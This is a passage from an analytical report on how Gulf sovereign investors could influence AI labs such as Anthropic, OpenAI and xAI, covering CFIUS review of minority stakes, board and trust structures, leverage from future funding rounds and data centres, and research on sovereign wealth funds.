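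Comparing how one investor treated two labs removes some of these differences. QIA invested in both Anthropic and xAI in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). Anthropic had privately ruled out Gulf data centres by then, so at least one Gulf fund was evidently willing to buy shares without also getting a data centre.

Humain signed a data centre agreement with xAI in November 2025 and three months later announced a $3 billion investment in the company, which it described as building on the partnership. No published report says that xAI had to accept one to get the other. But one analyst told Fortune that Humain's new venture fund was "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", meant to draw companies to Saudi computing power. Amodei had worried that the largest sums would come with requests of this kind. xAI's case shows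 that a Gulf investor may combine an investment with a data centre deal, but not that Anthropic would have had to accept both.

The three labs are also not independent cases. They share investors, and Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's data centres, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. At the full rate, Anthropic pays more than four times as much each quarter as X and xAI together earned in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic reportedly turned away Saudi investors in 2024, but it is now a major customer of SpaceX, which the Saudi state partly owns.

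## What influence a minority state investor can gain

MGX probably owns about 2 per cent of Anthropic, and the size of its stake in OpenAI is unknown. An owner with 2 per cent can't outvote the other shareholders together. It may still have influence because its contract gives it special rights or because the lab wants something else from it, such as more money or a place to build.

### Rights in the contract

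An investor in a private company gets whatever rights it can negotiate. Its shares may carry votes. It may get a board seat, or an observer who attends board meetings without voting. Information rights entitle it to regular financial accounts and sometimes to more. A veto lets even a tiny shareholder block particular steps, such as a sale of the company, without support from other shareholders.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that in 2023 the company created a board seat for investors in its Series C and later funding rounds to fill. QIA and MGX invested in later rounds, so they had a small part in choosing that director if the seat still existed by then and their shares carried votes. The shares ATIC bought from FTX were Series B, so they would not have counted in filling this seat.

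### How the United States reviews minority stakes

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for threats to national security. According to the Treasury, the committee's rules cover deals that give a foreign investor control, and some that don't if the investor gets certain information, rights or involvement.

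The rules on minority stakes apply to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab could qualify through its technology or through what its users type into its chatbot. According to the text of the regulation on the legal website FindLaw, a minority stake in such a business counts as a "covered investment" if it gives the foreign investor any one of these:

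- access to important technical information that the company has not made public
- a board seat, an observer's place, or the right to nominate a director
- involvement in the company's substantive decisions, other than by voting its shares

The size of the stake doesn't matter for these tests. A fund with 0.1 per cent meets them if it has a board observer, but ordinary votes alone are not enough, even with 3 per cent. From what is publicly known, MGX's stake in Anthropic does not meet them because it carries some votes but no board seat or technical access, though a private agreement could change that.

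The regulations, according to the copy on CustomsMobile, also say that a stake is passive only if the investor has no purpose other than passive investment and does nothing inconsistent with that purpose. In one example, a foreign company's purchase of voting shares is not passive because the company also negotiates the right to appoint a director.

The definition covers what an investor does as well as what its contract allows. A fund that holds only shares but presses a lab to build in its country has arguably stopped being passive, although the committee could act only if it learned of the conversation. QIA's policy of voting its shares and raising questions with management is harder to classify. Voting is not one of the three triggers, and asking a question is not taking part in a decision, but a large investor can ask for a change by repeatedly raising questions.

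A Gulf state can also own part of a lab through someone else's fund. In an example in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a foreign investor sits on a fund's advisory board but doesn't control the fund. The investor has no role at the company the fund invests in and gets no technical information, and its indirect stake in the company is not a covered investment. MGX's own $49 billion fund differs because Abu Dhabi's people choose its investments.

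These rules cover rights and access, so they would not apply to a chief executive who treats an investor leniently because he hopes it will invest again.

### How the labs limit their shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial interest in the company and elects some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Fundraising could therefore strengthen the trust instead of the investors. The trust now elects four of seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Existing trustees choose new ones, so an investor can't gain influence over the trust by buying shares.

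The founders' company has 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three board members. Anthropic warned buyers of its ordinary shares that they could not change the outcome "regardless of how they vote" (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

MGX's shares could still matter in a close vote if the founders are split. The founders' votes count as a block only if a majority of the founders agree. Otherwise, the block generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes. These shares would generally become voting shares if either company sold them to an unrelated buyer, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). A Gulf fund could therefore gain votes by buying Amazon's stake,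 though not enough to outvote the founders.

The trust is better at preventing a takeover than at preventing favours. In 2023 Anthropic said it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over management or strategy. If MGX asked for a data centre or a gentler policy paper, the request would go to executives, who are also responsible for raising money. The trust must receive notice of certain major actions, but a small favour would hardly be one of them. If the trust later learned of a favour, it could replace directors.

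OpenAI's shareholders have even less say over its board. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove every director, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A safety committee within the nonprofit can also stop the release of a model. These powers don't depend on the size of the foundation's stake, so MGX would not gain a say over the board by buying more shares. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which weakens this arrangement. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

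OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors pressured it into bringing him back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. MGX did not yet exist, and staff probably mattered more than investors. But the episode is the best evidence that a lab's funders can affect who runs it without electing any directors.

A stock market listing reduces some of this pressure. A listed company can sell shares to thousands of buyers at once, so it depends less on any one fund. A shareholder can still threaten to sell, which may lower the share price but takes no cash out of the company. A listing also improves disclosure. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including financing contracts with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo,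 2026). A big side agreement with a Gulf fund would now be harder to hide, though a small one might still not appear, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published.

OpenAI does not expect to list until 2027, so it still has to negotiate with large investors one by one.

### The prospect of more money

A lab that plans to raise money again has a reason to keep its current investors happy. Suppose it plans three more rounds of $40 billion each. A state fund owns 1 per cent of the lab and has been supplying a tenth of each round, so the lab expects another $12 billion from it. The fund asks the lab to leave the fund's country out of a report on government surveillance. The lab thinks that if it refuses, there is an even chance the fund will never invest again.

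The cost of refusing depends mostly on how much of the missing money other investors would replace.

| Situation | Fund's planned investment | Share that others would replace | Expected shortfall | Share of the $120 billion plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund supplies a tenth, investors plentiful | $12 billion | 90% | $0.6 billion | 0.5% |
| Fund supplies a tenth, investors scarce | $12 billion | 25% | $4.5 billion | 3.75% |
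| Fund supplies half, investors scarce | $60 billion | 25% | $22.5 billion | 19% |

The lab might also get a lower price for its shares. If the fund's departure made other investors offer 5 per cent less, the lab would have to issue about $6 billion more in shares to raise the same $120 billion. With an even chance of this, the expected cost is $3 billion, five times the expected shortfall when investors are plentiful. None of these figures depends on the fund's 1 per cent stake. A small fund's influence may therefore come mainly from what other investors would conclude if it left.

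Agreeing to change one report is tempting because it would cost the lab almost no money, but the fund can make another request before each round, and a lab that has agreed once will find it harder to refuse the next time. The fair comparison is between the consequences of refusing once and those of conceding three times, including the harm to the lab's reputation if any concession became public. The lab's bargaining position should improve with each completed round, because less of the fund's money is still to come.

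The fund would also lose by walking away. An investor that skipped Anthropic's February 2026 round would have missed a rise of up to 4.6 times in nine months. A threat to stop investing is therefore not very credible in a boom. It is more credible when prices are falling, which is also when the lab would struggle to find other investors. A lab can prepare by getting binding commitments for later rounds while investors are plentiful, and by limiting how much of a round any one state may supply.

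Anthropic is now closest to the first row of the table. Its listing and private placement added about $117 billion after fees to the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculated from its earlier accounts. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic has enough cash to refuse MGX for some time, but not to cover all of its roughly $900 billion in commitments. OpenAI was not short of cash in autumn 2026, but it may have been closer to the last row then, because the UAE group was in talks to provide up to half of its funding round.

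Anthropic's suppliers have more dependable leverage because their conditions are in contracts. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes in place of rent for chips, according to Rijo. Zinner points out that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, none of the reported investments by Gulf funds in Anthropic comes with conditions like these.

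The best evidence that a fund used later funding rounds to pressure a lab would be messages or drafts showing that the lab changed a decision while negotiating with the fund. Outsiders can usually see only the timing. They could check whether a lab that used to criticise chip sales to the UAE stopped doing so before MGX invested, but it might have stopped for other reasons, such as a change of policy in Washington.

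### Land, customers and friendships

A host state's power over a data centre grows as the lab builds. The lab can go elsewhere before construction starts, but once it depends on thousands of chips at the site, it also depends on the state for electricity, permits and staff visas. American security conditions on the chips don't prevent officials from delaying a permit.

Some of this pressure would be fairly easy to detect. Researchers could ask ChatGPT the same questions about Emirati politics inside and outside the UAE and compare the answers. A difference would suggest that OpenAI had adapted the service, though it might have done so to comply with local law rather than to please an investor. OpenAI could also publish how many requests for user data it receives from the government and how many it refuses. A permit that stalled soon after a refusal would be suspicious, but probably only people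 inside the project would notice.

Customers have similar influence. A government that buys AI for its ministries and schools can take its business elsewhere, or suggest that it might. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut came as a UAE delegation was trying to deepen its engagement with American companies. This doesn't show that the delegation asked Anthropic for anything, but investment and sales can easily come up in the same conversation.

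Comparing a customer's contract with the lab's published usage rules could show whether the customer gets special treatment, but the lab's enforcement of those rules would reveal even more. If a lab closed the accounts of other countries' police forces for using its model to monitor dissidents but let an Emirati agency do the same, the agency would be getting special treatment regardless of its contract's terms. Outsiders rarely learn about such decisions, so the lab would need to give an independent auditor access to them.

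Personal ties are the hardest to assess. An executive who likes an investor may trust its assurances too easily, even if the investor never makes an improper request. Altman has called Tahnoon a dear friend and has also given business reasons for building in the Gulf, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether the friendship or the business case mattered more. Public records of meetings and gifts would help, as would evidence that executives left the room when the board discussed a friend's proposal.

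### What research on sovereign wealth funds has found

It is unclear in theory whether state funds act politically. According to a study abstract in GDELT Project's *Leviathan As Foreign Investor*, state funds may be unable to pursue political goals because they have limited control over the companies they invest in. But their state ownership raises security concerns, which could make their investments more sensitive to relations between countries than those of private firms.

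*A Financial Force to be Reckoned With?*, a review of share-price studies, reports that a company's share price typically rises by 1 to 3 per cent when a state fund buys in, compared with 5 per cent for similar purchases by private investors. The gap may arise because investors expect political interference, or because they expect state funds to be less useful owners who don't push managers to perform. Bortolotti (2015) argued that the existing research gave incomplete evidence about how state funds affect the value of listed companies.

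Veljko Fotak and his co-authors came closer to separating the two explanations by comparing different kinds of state fund. According to CIO's *When (and Where) Activist Investing Goes Wrong*, they found the worst returns where a government could easily interfere in its fund, especially if the fund bought a large or controlling stake and took a board seat. This fits political interference better than neglect, since governments could direct these funds and the funds had the power to act. But many funds stayed out of corporate governance to avoid a political backlash. In a sample of 355 companies that state funds had bought into, the funds gained board seats at only 53.

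*Cross-border Majority Investments of GCC Sovereign*, a study of Gulf funds, is more reassuring. It found that when these funds bought large stakes abroad, they considered the country, including how well it protected shareholders, but not the target company's finances. The study took this as a sign that profit was not their only motive, but concluded that Gulf governments were not using majority stakes to pursue strategic interests. The more transparent funds were more likely to buy large stakes, and mostly did so outside strategic industries. AI is a highly strategic industry, so the finding may not apply to it.

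Political motives also appear to influence which American companies state funds choose. Paul Calluzzo and his colleagues found that some funds bought shares in big campaign contributors, seemingly as political insurance, according to Smith School of Business' *Sovereign Wealth Funds Playing Politics*. A fund might value a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic for the same reason, since both companies have access to senior officials in Washington. But the study is about which shares the funds buy, and those purchases don't show that a fund asked a company for political protection, because it could hope for protection without asking.

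This research is only a rough guide to the labs. The typical state purchase in the review was a stake of around 20 per cent, whereas MGX owns 2 per cent of Anthropic and has no known board seat, so it lacks the powers associated with the worst results in Fotak's study. Share prices would also be a poor measure of the harm that matters most here, because an investor could weaken a lab's stance on authoritarian AI without lowering its profits, and might even raise them.

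### Has a Gulf investor changed a company's behaviour?

Showing that an investor changed a company's behaviour requires knowing what the investor asked for, what the company then did, and whether the company would have done it anyway. No known case at OpenAI or Anthropic meets that standard. Investors usually make such requests privately, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none occurred.

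The most suggestive evidence of investor influence is the timing of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements in Abu Dhabi, which came just before the first money from its autumn round arrived. But OpenAI had long wanted Emirati partners and needed little persuading. No comparable case is known at Anthropic.

Cerebras and xAI aren't clear cases of investor influence either. American regulators held up Cerebras's listing, and xAI had business reasons for agreeing to build a data centre with Humain. The clearest documented change was made by a Gulf company, G42, which agreed to give up Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested in it.
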